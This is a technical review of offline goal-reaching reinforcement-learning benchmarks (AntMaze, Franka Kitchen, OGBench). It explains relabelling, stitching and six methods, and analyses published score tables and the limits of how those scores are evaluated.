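# Benchmarks for Offline Goal-Reaching: AntMaze, Kitchen, CALVIN, Procgen Mazes and OGBench

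## What an offline goal-reaching benchmark contains

An offline goal-reaching benchmark is a standard test of how well a program can learn to control something, usually a simulated robot, from recordings alone. Such programs use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing sequences of actions. A reinforcement-learning program usually learns by acting, observing the result and adjusting, but an offline program learns only from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, called the offline dataset. After training, the tester sets a goal, such as having the robot stand in the far corner of a maze, and measures how often the program reaches it.

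Offline goal-reaching is attractive because undirected recordings cost little to collect, while practice with an untrained controller can be expensive or dangerous. A program that learned from such recordings to get from any situation to any other would also not need a reward designed for each new task. Researchers have measured progress on AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze), Franka Kitchen (a robot arm among household objects), CALVIN (a robot arm with a much larger store of undirected recordings), the Procgen mazes (which the program receives as images) and OGBench, a 2024 suite intended to remedy the faults of the earlier tests.

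### The formal problem

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem using a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution μ over starting states and a transition rule p(s′|s,a). The transition rule gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. For the four-legged robot in OGBench, a state is a list of 29 numbers, including the robot's position in the maze and its joint angles, and an action is a list of eight numbers.

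The dataset is a set of trajectories, each of the form (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T). They are unlabelled, which means that they carry no rewards and no record of what the behaviour was for. From them the program must learn a goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g), a function that takes the current state s and a goal g and outputs a probability for each action. For every goal g, the policy should maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = g) ], with t running from 0 to the time limit T.

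The term 1(sₜ = g) equals 1 when the robot is at the goal and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If the episode ends on arrival, reaching the goal after d steps is worth γᵈ. With γ = 0.99, arrival after 10 steps is worth about 0.90 and arrival after 100 steps about 0.37, so the objective is higher when the robot reaches the goal than when it doesn't, and higher the sooner it arrives.

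Many methods instead give a reward of −1 at every step where the agent is not at the goal and 0 at the goal, which ranks policies in the same order. The value function V(s,g) estimates how good state s is for reaching goal g, and Q(s,a,g) estimates the same for taking action a first. If transitions are deterministic and γ is 1, the optimal value under this reward is minus the number of steps on the shortest path to g, so V estimates a negative distance in time.

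The goal g is a complete state, so nobody has to decide which features of a situation matter. But a goal for the four-legged robot also specifies the angle of every joint, even though the tester cares only about the robot's position.

### Simulator, dataset, goals, success rule and score

Each task in *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), the collection that introduced AntMaze, consists of a dataset, typically of about a million steps, and a simulator for evaluation. Several tasks share one simulator and differ only in their data. "AntMaze" therefore names a family of tasks, and a score on it means little unless the reader knows which dataset the program learned from.

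The benchmark needs a simulator because stored data alone cannot show how well a policy performs. An image classifier can be tested on stored pictures with known labels, but a policy that picks different actions from the recorded ones soon reaches situations the data doesn't cover. Fu and colleagues considered two alternatives for real systems. The first, running each candidate on the real machine, is hard to standardise and share. The second is off-policy evaluation, which estimates performance statistically from the logs alone. They judged it too unreliable, since in a 2017 advertising contest that used it, the leading entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline despite an enormous dataset. They chose simulators that other researchers had already used heavily, and accepted some loss of realism.

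A benchmark also specifies evaluation goals, each consisting of a starting state and a goal state. Single-goal evaluation scores the policy on one fixed pair and multi-goal evaluation on several, since a policy trained to reach any goal can look good on one pair and fail on similar ones. A success rule defines how close the robot must get to the goal, because in a continuous space it practically never reaches a state exactly. In OGBench's maze tasks, success depends only on the distance between the robot and the goal location. In its block-moving tasks, it depends only on the position of each block, not on the block's orientation or the arm's pose. The policy therefore receives a full state as its goal but is graded on only a few of the numbers in it, and the unlabelled data doesn't indicate which ones. OGBench also offers a variant that supplies only the relevant numbers.

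A policy's score is either a success rate, the percentage of evaluation episodes in which it reaches the goal, or a normalised score, which rescales its total reward to roughly 0 to 100. In Kitchen, and in the goal-reaching use of CALVIN, each of four subtasks is worth 25, so a score of 50 could come from a policy that always finishes two subtasks or from one that finishes all four in half the episodes and none in the rest.

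The dataset largely determines what a benchmark tests, and two of its properties, optimality and coverage, are easy to confuse. Optimality is how close the recorded behaviour is to the quickest routes. Coverage is how much of the space of states and actions the data visits, regardless of the quality of the behaviour. A robot that always walks the shortest line through a maze produces near-optimal data with narrow coverage, so a policy that later drifts off that line has no data to guide it. A robot that moves at random produces data that is far from optimal but has broad coverage. Copying methods depend heavily on optimality because they reproduce the faults of the behaviour they copy. Methods that compare actions also need coverage, because they cannot learn that left is better than right at a junction where every recording turns left.

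Park and colleagues tested this in *OGBench* by adding different amounts of random noise to the actions of a scripted expert in two manipulation tasks. Policies trained on data without noise performed very poorly, even though the expert acted most efficiently in that data. Park and colleagues suggest that people collecting data for goal-reaching may need to prioritize coverage well above optimality. Both tasks were simulated and used scripted experts, so applying this to real robots is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

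### Hindsight relabelling

Unlabelled recordings contain no goals, so goals have to be supplied. Suppose a recording has five states, s₀ to s₄, joined by four actions, a₀ to a₃, and shows a robot walking down a corridor towards a door but stopping before it gets there. If the door is the goal, every step earns a reward of −1. *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a program learns nothing from such a trajectory.

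Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the door with a state that the robot did reach. If the new goal is s₃, the robot earns −1 at s₀, s₁ and s₂ and 0 at s₃. This gives the four states values of −3, −2, −1 and 0 along the recorded route, and a₀ becomes an example of a first step towards s₃. Each state can be paired with every later state as its goal, which gives four examples from s₀, three from s₁, two from s₂ and one from s₃. Four recorded actions therefore yield ten training examples, and a trajectory of a thousand steps yields about half a million.

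*GCHR* (2025) writes the goals available at step t as the set {φ(sₜ′) : t ≤ t′ ≤ T}, where φ extracts the part of a state that counts as a goal. When goals are full states, φ returns the state unchanged. The reference implementations in OGBench draw training goals from the current state, later states of the same trajectory, and random states from the whole dataset. A random goal usually belongs to another trajectory. In that case, the recorded trajectory doesn't show whether the goal can be reached from the current state or how quickly, so the label is useful only to methods that can infer this.

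Relabelling also accepts every route, however indirect. If the robot had walked in a circle between s₁ and s₃, the circle would count as an example of how to reach s₃.

### Stitching

Fu and colleagues describe how a program can get past these limits by combining parts of different recordings, which they call stitching. In their example, one recording runs from place A to place B and another from B to C, and the program combines them into a route from A to C that neither recording contains.

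Temporal-difference learning does this almost automatically, because it fits a value function by making each state's estimate agree with the estimate for the next state. Suppose each leg takes one step, C is the goal, and V(C,C) = 0. The second recording gives V(B,C) = −1 + V(C,C) = −1. The first recording, relabelled with C as a random goal, gives V(A,C) = −1 + V(B,C) = −2. This matches the correct distance of two steps, though no trajectory visits both A and C. A method that copies actions has no such update, and the goals it trains on from A are only those that followed A in the data, which do not include C.

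Some pairs of state and goal can be missing from a copying method's training examples however much data of the same kind is collected. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, suppose that the recordings come from several behaviours β_h, for instance people with different destinations h. Blending these gives a single policy, β(a|s) = Σ_h β_h(a|s) p(h|s), which in each state picks actions in the proportions found in the data. On average the blend visits every state as often as the original behaviours did, but where it goes after a particular state can differ. In their five-state example, none of the recorded behaviours travels from state 2 to state 4, but the blend sometimes does, through state 3. The pair "at 2, goal 4" therefore never appears in the training examples. They call the ability to handle such pairs combinatorial generalisation.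 They note that people also use "stitching" to mean other things, such as preferring a short route that the data shows only rarely, or improving on the recorded behaviour several times over.

Ghugare and colleagues predicted from this that copying methods would fail to stitch, and their experiments supported the prediction. They also found a remedy that keeps the copying but changes the recorded goal. It finds a state near that goal in another trajectory and uses a later state from that trajectory as the new goal, which requires a measure of which states are near each other. It is less clear how far stitching is specific to temporal-difference learning. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) treats it as characteristic of those methods, but lists several recent supervised methods with competitive stitching. In *OGBench*, Park and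 colleagues report that policies whose training goals all came from the same trajectory still stitched to some degree. They attribute this to the generalisation of neural networks and find it unsatisfying.

Stitching serves two purposes, and benchmarks differ in which they test. Ordinary stitching improves on suboptimal data. Given two trips from A to C, one with a clumsy first half and the other with a clumsy second half, it joins the two good halves. It doesn't help if every recording is already optimal. Goal stitching, a term from Park and colleagues, lets a policy reach more goals, and it is useful even when every trajectory is perfect. In their example, the dataset contains flawless recordings of a robot arm moving one object at a time, and the policy must join two recordings to move two objects in one episode.

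### Six methods

The same six methods recur in results on these benchmarks, and OGBench supplies a reference implementation of each.

| Method | What it learns from the data | Subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| GCBC | The recorded actions; no value function | No |
| GCIVL | The optimal value of states | No |
| GCIQL | The optimal value of states and of actions | No |
| QRL | The optimal value, in the form of a distance | No |
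| CRL | The value of the recorded behaviour | No |
| HIQL | The optimal value of states, as in GCIVL | Yes |

Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) trains a policy to copy recorded actions without evaluating whether they were good. It takes a recorded state and action, picks a later state from the same trajectory as the goal, and makes the action more probable under the policy by maximising the average of log π(a|s,g).

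The other five first fit a value function and then extract a policy from it, commonly in one of two ways. Advantage-weighted regression copies recorded actions but weights each example by a factor such as exp(α(V(s′,g) − V(s,g))), so that actions that brought the goal closer count for more. DDPG+BC shifts the policy towards the action with the highest Q value, while a second term keeps it near the recorded actions.

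GCIVL and GCIQL are goal-conditioned forms of implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed around a particular hazard. Standard Q-learning updates its estimates with the best value over all possible next actions, including actions that the dataset never shows. Estimates for those are guesses, the maximum picks out the most flattering guess, and an offline program never gets to try the action and find out. Implicit Q-learning looks only at recorded actions and approximates their maximum with an expectile loss,

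L(u) = |κ − 1(u < 0)| · u²,

where u is the target minus the current estimate and κ lies between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5 the loss treats errors in both directions alike, and the estimate settles at the mean. With a larger κ, targets above the estimate weigh more than targets below it. Suppose that the data shows two actions in some state equally often, one worth −4 and the other −10. The estimate is −7 at κ = 0.5, −5.8 at 0.7 and −4.6 at 0.9, and it approaches −4, the best recorded option, as κ approaches 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the parameter as a degree of optimism within the data, and gives 0.7 as a balance between exploiting the best recorded actions and being misled by noise in a finite sample.

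GCIQL fits two functions. V(s,g) is an expectile of Q over the recorded actions, and Q(s,a,g) is an ordinary average of r + γV(s′,g) over what followed the action. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler version, GCIVL, which drops Q and takes the expectile of r + γV(s′,g) directly. GCIVL can therefore learn values from recordings that lack actions, such as video, but it can overestimate them when outcomes are random. If −4 and −10 were equally likely results of a single action, the right value would be −7. GCIQL averages the two results and gets −7, whereas GCIVL at κ = 0.9 gets −4.6, as though the robot could choose the lucky outcome. Both methods are designed to estimate the optimal value within the data, and both produce a single policy without subgoals.

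*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) presents quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), which learns the optimal value as a distance between states and uses no subgoals. The shortest travel time d(s,g) obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from s to g through w is never faster than the best route from s to g. It need not be symmetric, since falling off a ledge is quicker than climbing back. A function with these properties is called a quasimetric, and QRL uses a neural network that can represent only quasimetrics. Training pushes randomly chosen pairs of states as far apart as possible while keeping the distance across each recorded transition at one step. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains until the shortest chain is taut, when the distance between the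 objects equals that chain's length. In the A, B, C example, the triangle inequality caps the distance from A to C at 2 and the pushing raises it to 2, so the stitching happens inside the network. They prove that QRL recovers the optimal value under idealised conditions, which include sufficient coverage and deterministic transitions.

Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) estimates which future states the recorded behaviour tends to reach. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give a classifier a state s, an action a and a candidate future state g, and train it to tell whether g came later in the same trajectory or was drawn at random. The best possible classifier outputs log[p(g|s,a)/p(g)], the logarithm of how much more likely g becomes once the robot has taken action a in state s. The ratio inside the logarithm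 is the Q function of the recorded behaviour, up to a factor that depends only on g. The policy then picks the actions that score highest. This is one step of improvement over the recordings, whereas implicit Q-learning makes many. Since C never followed A in the data, the classifier gets no positive example that links them. However, it learns from what happened after each action, so chance outcomes do not inflate its estimates as they do GCIVL's. CRL does not use subgoals either.

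Hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL) fits the same kind of value function as GCIVL and extracts two policies from it. The high-level policy takes the state and the final goal and outputs a subgoal k steps ahead, as a compact code learned by the value network. The low-level policy takes the state and that code and outputs an action. Both policies learn by advantage-weighted regression. The high-level policy learns to favour recorded states k steps later that are closer to the goal, and the low-level policy learns to favour recorded actions that lead towards the subgoal. Only the low-level policy needs recorded actions. Park and colleagues argue in *HIQL* that a single step hardly changes the distance to a remote goal, so small errors in the value function can hide which action is better, whereas candidate subgoals many steps apart differ more in their distance to the goal. They support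 this with an error formula for a one-dimensional example. HIQL learns its values with the same loss as GCIVL, so it is also optimistic about random outcomes.

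## AntMaze: play and diverse data, tested on one goal

AntMaze is one of the tasks researchers have used most often to compare these methods. It belongs to D4RL and is based on a simpler D4RL task, Maze2D, in which a program pushes a ball through a maze to a fixed location. Fu and colleagues kept the mazes and replaced the ball with the Ant, a simulated robot with four legs and eight motorised joints. The main difficulty in Maze2D is finding the route, but in AntMaze the program must also learn to walk and turn. The reward is 1 when the ant reaches the goal and 0 at every other step, so it gives no guidance on either skill.

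The three mazes are umaze (a U-shaped corridor), medium and large. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), an episode may last 700 steps in umaze and 1,000 in the other two. These limits are generous, since Park and colleagues estimate in *OGBench* that even the longest of these tasks can be done in about 400 steps. The normalised score is the percentage of episodes in which the ant reaches the goal.

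### The recordings

Fu and colleagues made the recordings with a policy they trained to walk to a commanded position and the route planner from Maze2D, which turns a destination into a list of waypoints along the corridors. When the ant comes within a set distance of one waypoint, the controller directs it to the next.

The recorded state does not include the waypoint the ant was heading for, so two recordings can show the ant in the same position and pose but with different actions. Behaviour that depends on more than the current state is called non-Markovian. A policy that sees only the current state and the final goal cannot reproduce it exactly. Fu and colleagues included this behaviour deliberately, because hand-written controllers and human demonstrators may behave the same way.

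The datasets differ in where the ant starts and where the planner sends it:

| Dataset type | Start | Destination | D4RL mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-goal | One fixed location | One fixed location | umaze |
| Play | Hand-picked locations | Other hand-picked locations | medium, large |
| Diverse | Random locations | Random locations | umaze, medium, large |

This makes six datasets. The word "play" is a little misleading, because a planner directs every AntMaze trajectory to a chosen spot, whereas in robotics the word often refers to people moving a robot about with no particular aim. The AntMaze data is undirected only in that the chosen spot need not be the one used in the test.

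Jiang and colleagues later added AntMaze-Ultra, which has its own play and diverse datasets and a maze twice the size of D4RL's largest. *HIQL*, by Park and colleagues, uses the medium, large and Ultra datasets and describes each as 999 trajectories of 1,000 steps.

Almost every method that Fu and colleagues tried in 2020 failed in the larger mazes. Only two of the nine offline methods ever reached the goal in the large maze. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which constrains the policy to stay close to the data, scored 15.8 on play data and 14.9 on diverse data, and BCQ scored 6.7 and 2.2. A method that learned by practising in the simulator scored 0 on all six tasks, presumably because it never reached the goal and so never received a reward.

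With scores this low, Fu and colleagues had to show that the tasks were possible. They plotted the trajectories and confirmed that the ant had walked every corridor several times. They also argued that the ant follows the same planner as the ball, and that most methods could solve the mazes with the ball. This argument was weaker, since they also reported that the large maze was surprisingly hard for most methods even with the ball. Later scores showed that the tasks were possible.

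### From a location to a goal vector

D4RL's AntMaze was designed for policies that receive only the current state, not for goal-conditioned policies. The rewards stored with the data encode the goal. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* adds that the simulator samples the exact goal from a small region without showing it to the policy, which makes the scores noisier.

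To test goal-conditioned methods on the task, Park and colleagues replaced the stored rewards in *HIQL* with the usual −1 away from the goal and 0 at the goal, and trained on relabelled goals. At test time they needed a complete state to use as the goal, but the benchmark supplies only a position. Of the 29 numbers in the ant's state, the first two are its x and y coordinates and the other 27 describe its body. They put the target position in the first two places and copied the rest from the first observation in the dataset. If that observation is o = (o₁, …, o₂₉) and the target position is (x\*, y\*), the goal is

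g = (x\*, y\*, o₃, o₄, …, o₂₉).

To match this goal exactly, the ant would have to stand at the target location in whatever pose it had at the start of the first recording. The dataset may contain no such state. Most training goals near that location show the ant mid-stride, so the policy must have learned that position matters and pose hardly does.

The ant's pose could in principle cause a method to fail here. HIQL normally compresses its subgoals into a code of ten numbers, which might help it discard the pose, but a version without the code did about as well in the medium and large mazes. The extra numbers describing the pose therefore probably do little harm in AntMaze.

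### How much the label changes

In *HIQL*, Park and colleagues tested their method and six others on both kinds of data in three mazes. This report has not yet described four of the six. HGCBC is two-level behavioural cloning, in which one policy copies subgoals and the other copies actions. GC-POR also has two levels, but its subgoal is always the next state. TT (Trajectory Transformer) models whole trajectories as sequences, and TAP plans over compressed pieces of trajectory. The paper's GC-IQL appears here as GCIVL, because *OGBench* lists the same scores under that name.

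| Method | Medium, play | Medium, diverse | Large, play | Large, diverse | Ultra, play | Ultra, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 71.9 | 67.3 | 23.1 | 20.2 | 20.7 | 14.4 |
| HGCBC | 66.3 | 71.6 | 64.7 | 63.9 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| GCIVL | 70.9 | 63.5 | 56.5 | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.6 |
| GC-POR | 71.4 | 74.8 | 63.2 | 49.0 | 31.0 | 29.8 |
| TT | 93.3 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| TAP | 78.0 | 85.0 | 74.0 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 26.0 |
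| HIQL | 84.1 | 86.8 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 39.2 | 52.9 |
| HIQL without the code | 87.0 | 89.9 | 81.2 | 87.3 | 56.0 | 52.6 |

Whether the data is labelled play or diverse makes little difference to the scores. The play score is higher in 11 of the 24 pairs and the diverse score in 13. Averaged over the eight rows, the gap is about two points in each maze, with diverse data ahead in medium and Ultra and play data ahead in large. Maze size matters far more. GCIVL averages 67 in the medium maze, 54 in the large one and 26 in Ultra.

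Some gaps are wide, such as GC-POR's 14 points in the large maze and HIQL's 14 in Ultra, but scores also varied a great deal between training runs. Each score is an average over eight runs, except those for TT and TAP, which Park and colleagues took from earlier work. GC-POR's standard deviations in the large maze are 16 and 17 points. If the runs are independent, only one of the 18 gaps with a reported standard deviation exceeds twice its standard error, which is about what chance would produce.

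GCBC and GCIVL scored a little higher on play data in all three mazes, but this may not be a real effect. When Park and colleagues retuned both methods for *OGBench*, both scored higher on diverse data in the large maze. GCBC scored 41 on diverse data and 39 on play data, and GCIVL scored 64 and 58.

One set of results suggests that the "play" or "diverse" label can matter. *Minari* (2026), which presents a library of reinforcement-learning datasets, regenerated the AntMaze data because the original depended on unmaintained software, and tested six standard offline algorithms on the new data. The best algorithm scored 70.0 on medium play data, 86.7 on large play data and 72.8 on average across AntMaze. If that average weights the six datasets equally, the algorithm averaged about 42 on the medium and large diverse datasets, against 78 on the two play datasets. The same calculation puts the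 other five algorithms lower on diverse data as well.

It is unclear why the new diverse data should be harder. *Minari*'s developers used a different route planner, and their scores come from the best checkpoint of each run rather than the last. For the original D4RL data, though, it is reasonable to treat play and diverse as two samples of much the same problem, so gains on both do not show that a method can handle two different kinds of behaviour.

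### Whether AntMaze tests stitching

Fu and colleagues introduced AntMaze to test stitching with a more complicated body than a ball, and *GoldenStart* (2026) still presents it as a test of stitching trajectories together from undirected data. But in *OGBench*, Park and colleagues list D4RL's AntMaze among the tasks that do not require goal stitching. They cite Ghugare and colleagues for this and report no experiment of their own, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

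Ghugare and colleagues' theory predicts that copying methods do not stitch, yet these methods had done very well on D4RL's mazes. To explain this, they looked at the data and found that it already contained most of the start and goal pairs used in testing. In their sketch of how Fu and colleagues collected the data, the ant sets out from one region towards one of several goal regions, and the test draws its starts and goals from similar regions. A policy can then pass the test by reproducing journeys that appear in full in the data.

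Their sketch is approximate, and it fits the play data better than the diverse data, whose starts Fu and colleagues describe as random. But nearly a thousand trajectories with random endpoints would probably also include some that pass the test start and later the test goal. Each recording is long enough for this, since it runs for 1,000 steps and the longest task needs about 400.

To get a proper test of stitching, Ghugare and colleagues collected new data in the same three layouts, with both the ball and the ant. They made two changes:

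- They gave each data-collecting policy its own region of the maze, with only a small overlap between regions. At test time the start lies in one region and the goal in another, so no recording contains the journey, and the policy has to change from one set of recordings to another in the overlap.
- They randomised starts and destinations within each region. In D4RL's data the ant's direction depends largely on where it is. In the top row of umaze, for example, it always walks right. In the new data it walks both ways along that row, and the policy has to look at the goal to know which way to turn.

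Each of the six tasks used between two and six start and goal pairs. Ghugare and colleagues trained two imitation methods five times each. RvS uses an ordinary neural network that takes the current state and the goal as input. Decision Transformer (DT) also takes the last few states and actions. Both methods struggled to reach the goals, but swapping in goals from nearby trajectories improved each of them on five of the six tasks.

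As the theory predicts, DT improved little when trained on ten times the usual amount of the same kind of ball data (ten million steps), and adding layers to the network made no difference.

Ghugare and colleagues traced the copying methods' occasional successes to accidental regularities in the data. In a toy problem with five states, three of ten trained copies of DT reached a goal that the data never paired with the start. Those three had learned to move up from the start whatever the goal was, which happened to be right. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct action there depended on the goal, all ten copies failed. In a second toy problem, the same kind of change reduced DT's successes from ten out of ten to none.

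The second change to the maze data matters for the same reason. If the direction of travel in the data depends on location, a policy can ignore the goal and follow the usual direction at each location, and testing on a single goal may not reveal this. In Fu and colleagues' D4RL results, plain behavioural cloning, which receives no goal, scored 65 on the fixed-goal umaze data and 55 on the diverse umaze data, so following the usual direction is often enough in the smallest maze. Behavioural cloning scored 0 on the medium and large mazes.

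Ghugare and colleagues emphasise the comparison between copying methods with and without their remedy. This shows that copying fails on the new data, but it gives less evidence about how well temporal-difference learning would do on the same data.

Scores on the original D4RL data support their reading, though. If AntMaze required stitching, methods without a mechanism for it should do badly, and several do well. In the medium maze, GCBC scored about as high as GCIVL in *HIQL*, although GCBC only copies and GCIVL uses temporal-difference learning. The large maze separates them, but the scores on its diverse data suggest another explanation:

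| | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | GCBC, 20.2 | HGCBC, 63.9 |
| Learned values | GCIVL, 50.7 | HIQL, 88.2 |

Adding a second level to copying raised the score by 44 points, while adding a value function raised it by 31. HGCBC outscored GCIVL without a value function. CRL, whose updates also do not stitch, scored 79 on the same data in *OGBench*, against 64 for both GCIVL and GCIQL. These results suggest that the hard part of AntMaze is moving in the right direction over several hundred steps, and that joining separate recordings matters less.

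D4RL's AntMaze doesn't require goal stitching, but ordinary stitching may still help, because the recorded ant does not always walk efficiently and a value function can favour the better stretches. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) describes the benchmark as a testbed for long-horizon credit assignment (working out which early actions led to a much later reward), which fits the evidence better.

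### One goal or five

In AntMaze, D4RL tests a policy on one start and one goal. This suits ordinary offline methods, which are meant to learn a single task, and *OGBench* calls AntMaze an excellent benchmark for that purpose. But one start-goal pair is a very small sample for testing a goal-conditioned policy, and *OGBench* also points out that Fu and colleagues tailored the data to that one task.

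Later researchers added goals. Ghugare and colleagues used their two to six pairs, and Park and colleagues built the AntMaze tasks in *OGBench* around five, with the exact start and goal varied slightly from one episode to the next. To show the difference, Park and colleagues ran the same six methods on D4RL's large maze and on their own dataset for the same layout:

| Method | D4RL diverse, one goal | D4RL play, one goal | OGBench, five goals |
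|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 41 | 39 | 24 |
| GCIVL | 64 | 58 | 16 |
| GCIQL | 64 | 55 | 34 |
| QRL | 37 | 38 | 75 |
| CRL | 79 | 74 | 83 |
| HIQL | 87 | 87 | 91 |

GCIQL leads QRL by 27 points on D4RL's diverse data but trails it by 41 over the five goals of OGBench's task. Each score is again an average over eight runs, and the reversal is far too large to be noise. Someone who chose between them by their D4RL scores would have picked the worse method for OGBench's task. Park and colleagues conclude that testing on one goal is limited and can mislead.

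The conclusion is sensible, but the data changed along with the number of goals, so either could have moved the scores. In each D4RL trajectory, the ant heads for one destination, while in OGBench's large-maze dataset it reaches one random goal after another within a trajectory, controlled by a different walking policy with added noise.

The change of goals alone could in principle produce the reversal, if D4RL's single goal is unrepresentative. If that goal were one of the five and the policies behaved the same in both tests, QRL could score 37 on it and still average 75 overall by averaging 84.5 on the other four. GCIQL could score 64 on it and still average 34 overall if it averaged 26.5 on the other four.

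An earlier experiment suggests that the data matters at least as much. In *HIQL*, Park and colleagues tested a version of the large maze in which the ant sees camera images in place of its coordinates. They kept D4RL's single goal and trained on three datasets. Two were the familiar play and diverse data, and the third consisted of new trajectories in which the ant visits several goals in one episode, much as in OGBench's data. The scores fell sharply on the third:

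| Method | Diverse | Play | Several goals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 71.4 | 64.4 | 33.2 |
| HGCBC | 35.1 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| GCIVL | 72.6 | 70.4 | 22.1 |
| GC-POR | 47.4 | 57.0 | 16.1 |
| HIQL | 80.5 | 78.4 | 45.7 |

The maze, the test and the goal stayed the same, but GCIVL lost about 50 points and went from slightly above GCBC to 11 points below it. In the OGBench comparison, GCIVL similarly falls from 64 to 16 and ends up behind GCBC. Changing the data can therefore reverse the ranking of these two methods even when the goal stays the same.

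The experiment with images did not include GCIQL or QRL, and learning from images adds its own difficulties, so it cannot explain why the order of those two reversed. A cleaner test would train each method once on one dataset, then score the same policies on one goal and on five. Until someone does this for GCIQL and QRL, the safest reading is that rankings of goal-conditioned methods on D4RL's large maze are unreliable, partly because of its data and partly because it tests a single goal.

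The unreliability is also limited. HIQL ranks first and CRL second on all three datasets in the OGBench comparison, and only the four weaker methods change places. QRL moves from last to third, and GCIVL drops to last.

### Room for improvement in 2025 and 2026

Whether AntMaze still separates good methods from poor ones depends on the maze. Umaze no longer separates the best methods from each other. On *Minari*'s regenerated version, four of the six algorithms scored 92 or more with fixed-goal data, and one scored 100. The medium maze was close to its ceiling by 2023, when TT's published scores were 93 and 100.

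*Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) leaves out umaze and keeps the four medium and large AntMaze datasets, which it counts among the relatively harder tasks in D4RL.

The large maze still separates strong methods from weak ones, but not the best methods from each other. HIQL reached 86 to 88 in 2023, and the best algorithm on *Minari*'s large play data scored 86.7 in November 2026, while the other five scored between 20 and 33. *Q-Flow* (2026) likewise reports clear gains in the large mazes over FQL, an earlier method. Both use a flow model, which learns to turn random noise into actions. Compared with strong methods of a related type, Q-Flow only matches or exceeds their scores on several tasks.

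Differences between high-scoring methods are hard to measure. *HIQL* evaluates each policy over 50 episodes. If a policy's true success rate is 87%, its score over 50 episodes has a standard error of nearly five points from chance alone. Averaging over eight runs reduces this error, but differences between the runs add to it. A score of 90 against HIQL's 87 is therefore only weak evidence that a method is better.

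Researchers still use the benchmark. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* called it canonical in October 2026. However, this paper, *Q-Flow* and *GoldenStart* all use AntMaze as Fu and colleagues designed it, for methods that maximise a reward on one task, and *Q-Flow* runs it as an additional check alongside OGBench. For goal-conditioned methods, AntMaze-Ultra leaves the clearest room for improvement in the D4RL family. The best score on it in *HIQL* was 56, from the version without the subgoal code, but AntMaze-Ultra also relies on a single goal, like the older tasks.

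## Franka Kitchen: complete, partial and mixed demonstrations

In Franka Kitchen, a robot arm has to manipulate several objects in one episode, for instance by opening a microwave, moving a kettle and switching on a light. The goal is an arrangement of objects rather than a location, and the recordings come from people rather than a route planner. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues introduced the kitchen and recorded the data in *Relay Policy Learning* (2019), and Fu and colleagues added both to D4RL the following year.

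### The kitchen and the recordings

The robot is a simulated Franka arm with nine motorised joints, seven in the arm and two in the gripper. The kitchen around it has a microwave, a kettle, four burners with knobs, a light switch, two hinged cabinets and a sliding cabinet. The state is a list of 30 numbers, nine for the robot and 21 for the objects. An action sets the speed of each joint.

Gupta and colleagues collected 400 recordings of people steering the arm in virtual reality. In each recording, the person moves four different objects in turn. Gupta and colleagues call this play data, although *D5RL* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark that reuses the recordings, describes them as expert-level demonstrations of moving various sets of four objects in a fixed order. The data is undirected only in that the four objects in a recording may differ from the four in the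 test.

Gupta and colleagues used the recordings to train an initial two-level policy, then improved it by trial and error in the simulator. In the copying stage, the high-level policy learns to output a state up to 30 steps ahead, and the low-level policy learns the actions that led to that state. HGCBC, the two-level copying method in the AntMaze results, follows this design. Gupta and colleagues tested their policies on 17 sets of four objects. People had moved each set together in the recordings, so no test goal was a new combination.

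### D4RL's three datasets

Fu and colleagues wanted to find out how much a method depends on seeing the whole task done. They made three datasets from the recordings. The target subtasks always include the microwave, the kettle and the light switch, but the fourth varies:

| Dataset | Steps | Recordings that complete all four subtasks | Fourth subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3,680 | All | Sliding cabinet |
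| Partial | 136,950 | Some | Sliding cabinet |
| Mixed | 136,950 | None | Bottom burner |

The complete dataset is very small, with 19 episodes in the converted copy that de Lazcano describes in *Complete*. Fu and colleagues expected imitation to solve this dataset easily because every episode shows the four subtasks in order, but behavioural cloning scored 33.8, the same as on the partial dataset. Nineteen episodes probably give a cloned policy little guidance once it drifts from the demonstrated path.

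A method that copies demonstrations could in principle succeed on the partial dataset by picking out the recordings that solve the task. This can't work on the mixed dataset, and Fu and colleagues wrote that a program must instead assemble the relevant pieces of the recordings. They concluded that the mixed dataset requires the most generalisation of the three.

Work on goal-conditioned methods has concentrated on the partial and mixed datasets. In *HIQL*, Park and colleagues built the goal vector much as they did for AntMaze. They set the object values to the target arrangement and copied the robot's joint values from the first observation in the dataset. The goal state therefore has the objects in their target arrangement and the arm in its starting posture. A demonstrator who stops after the fourth object never produces that state, so even the partial dataset may not contain it.

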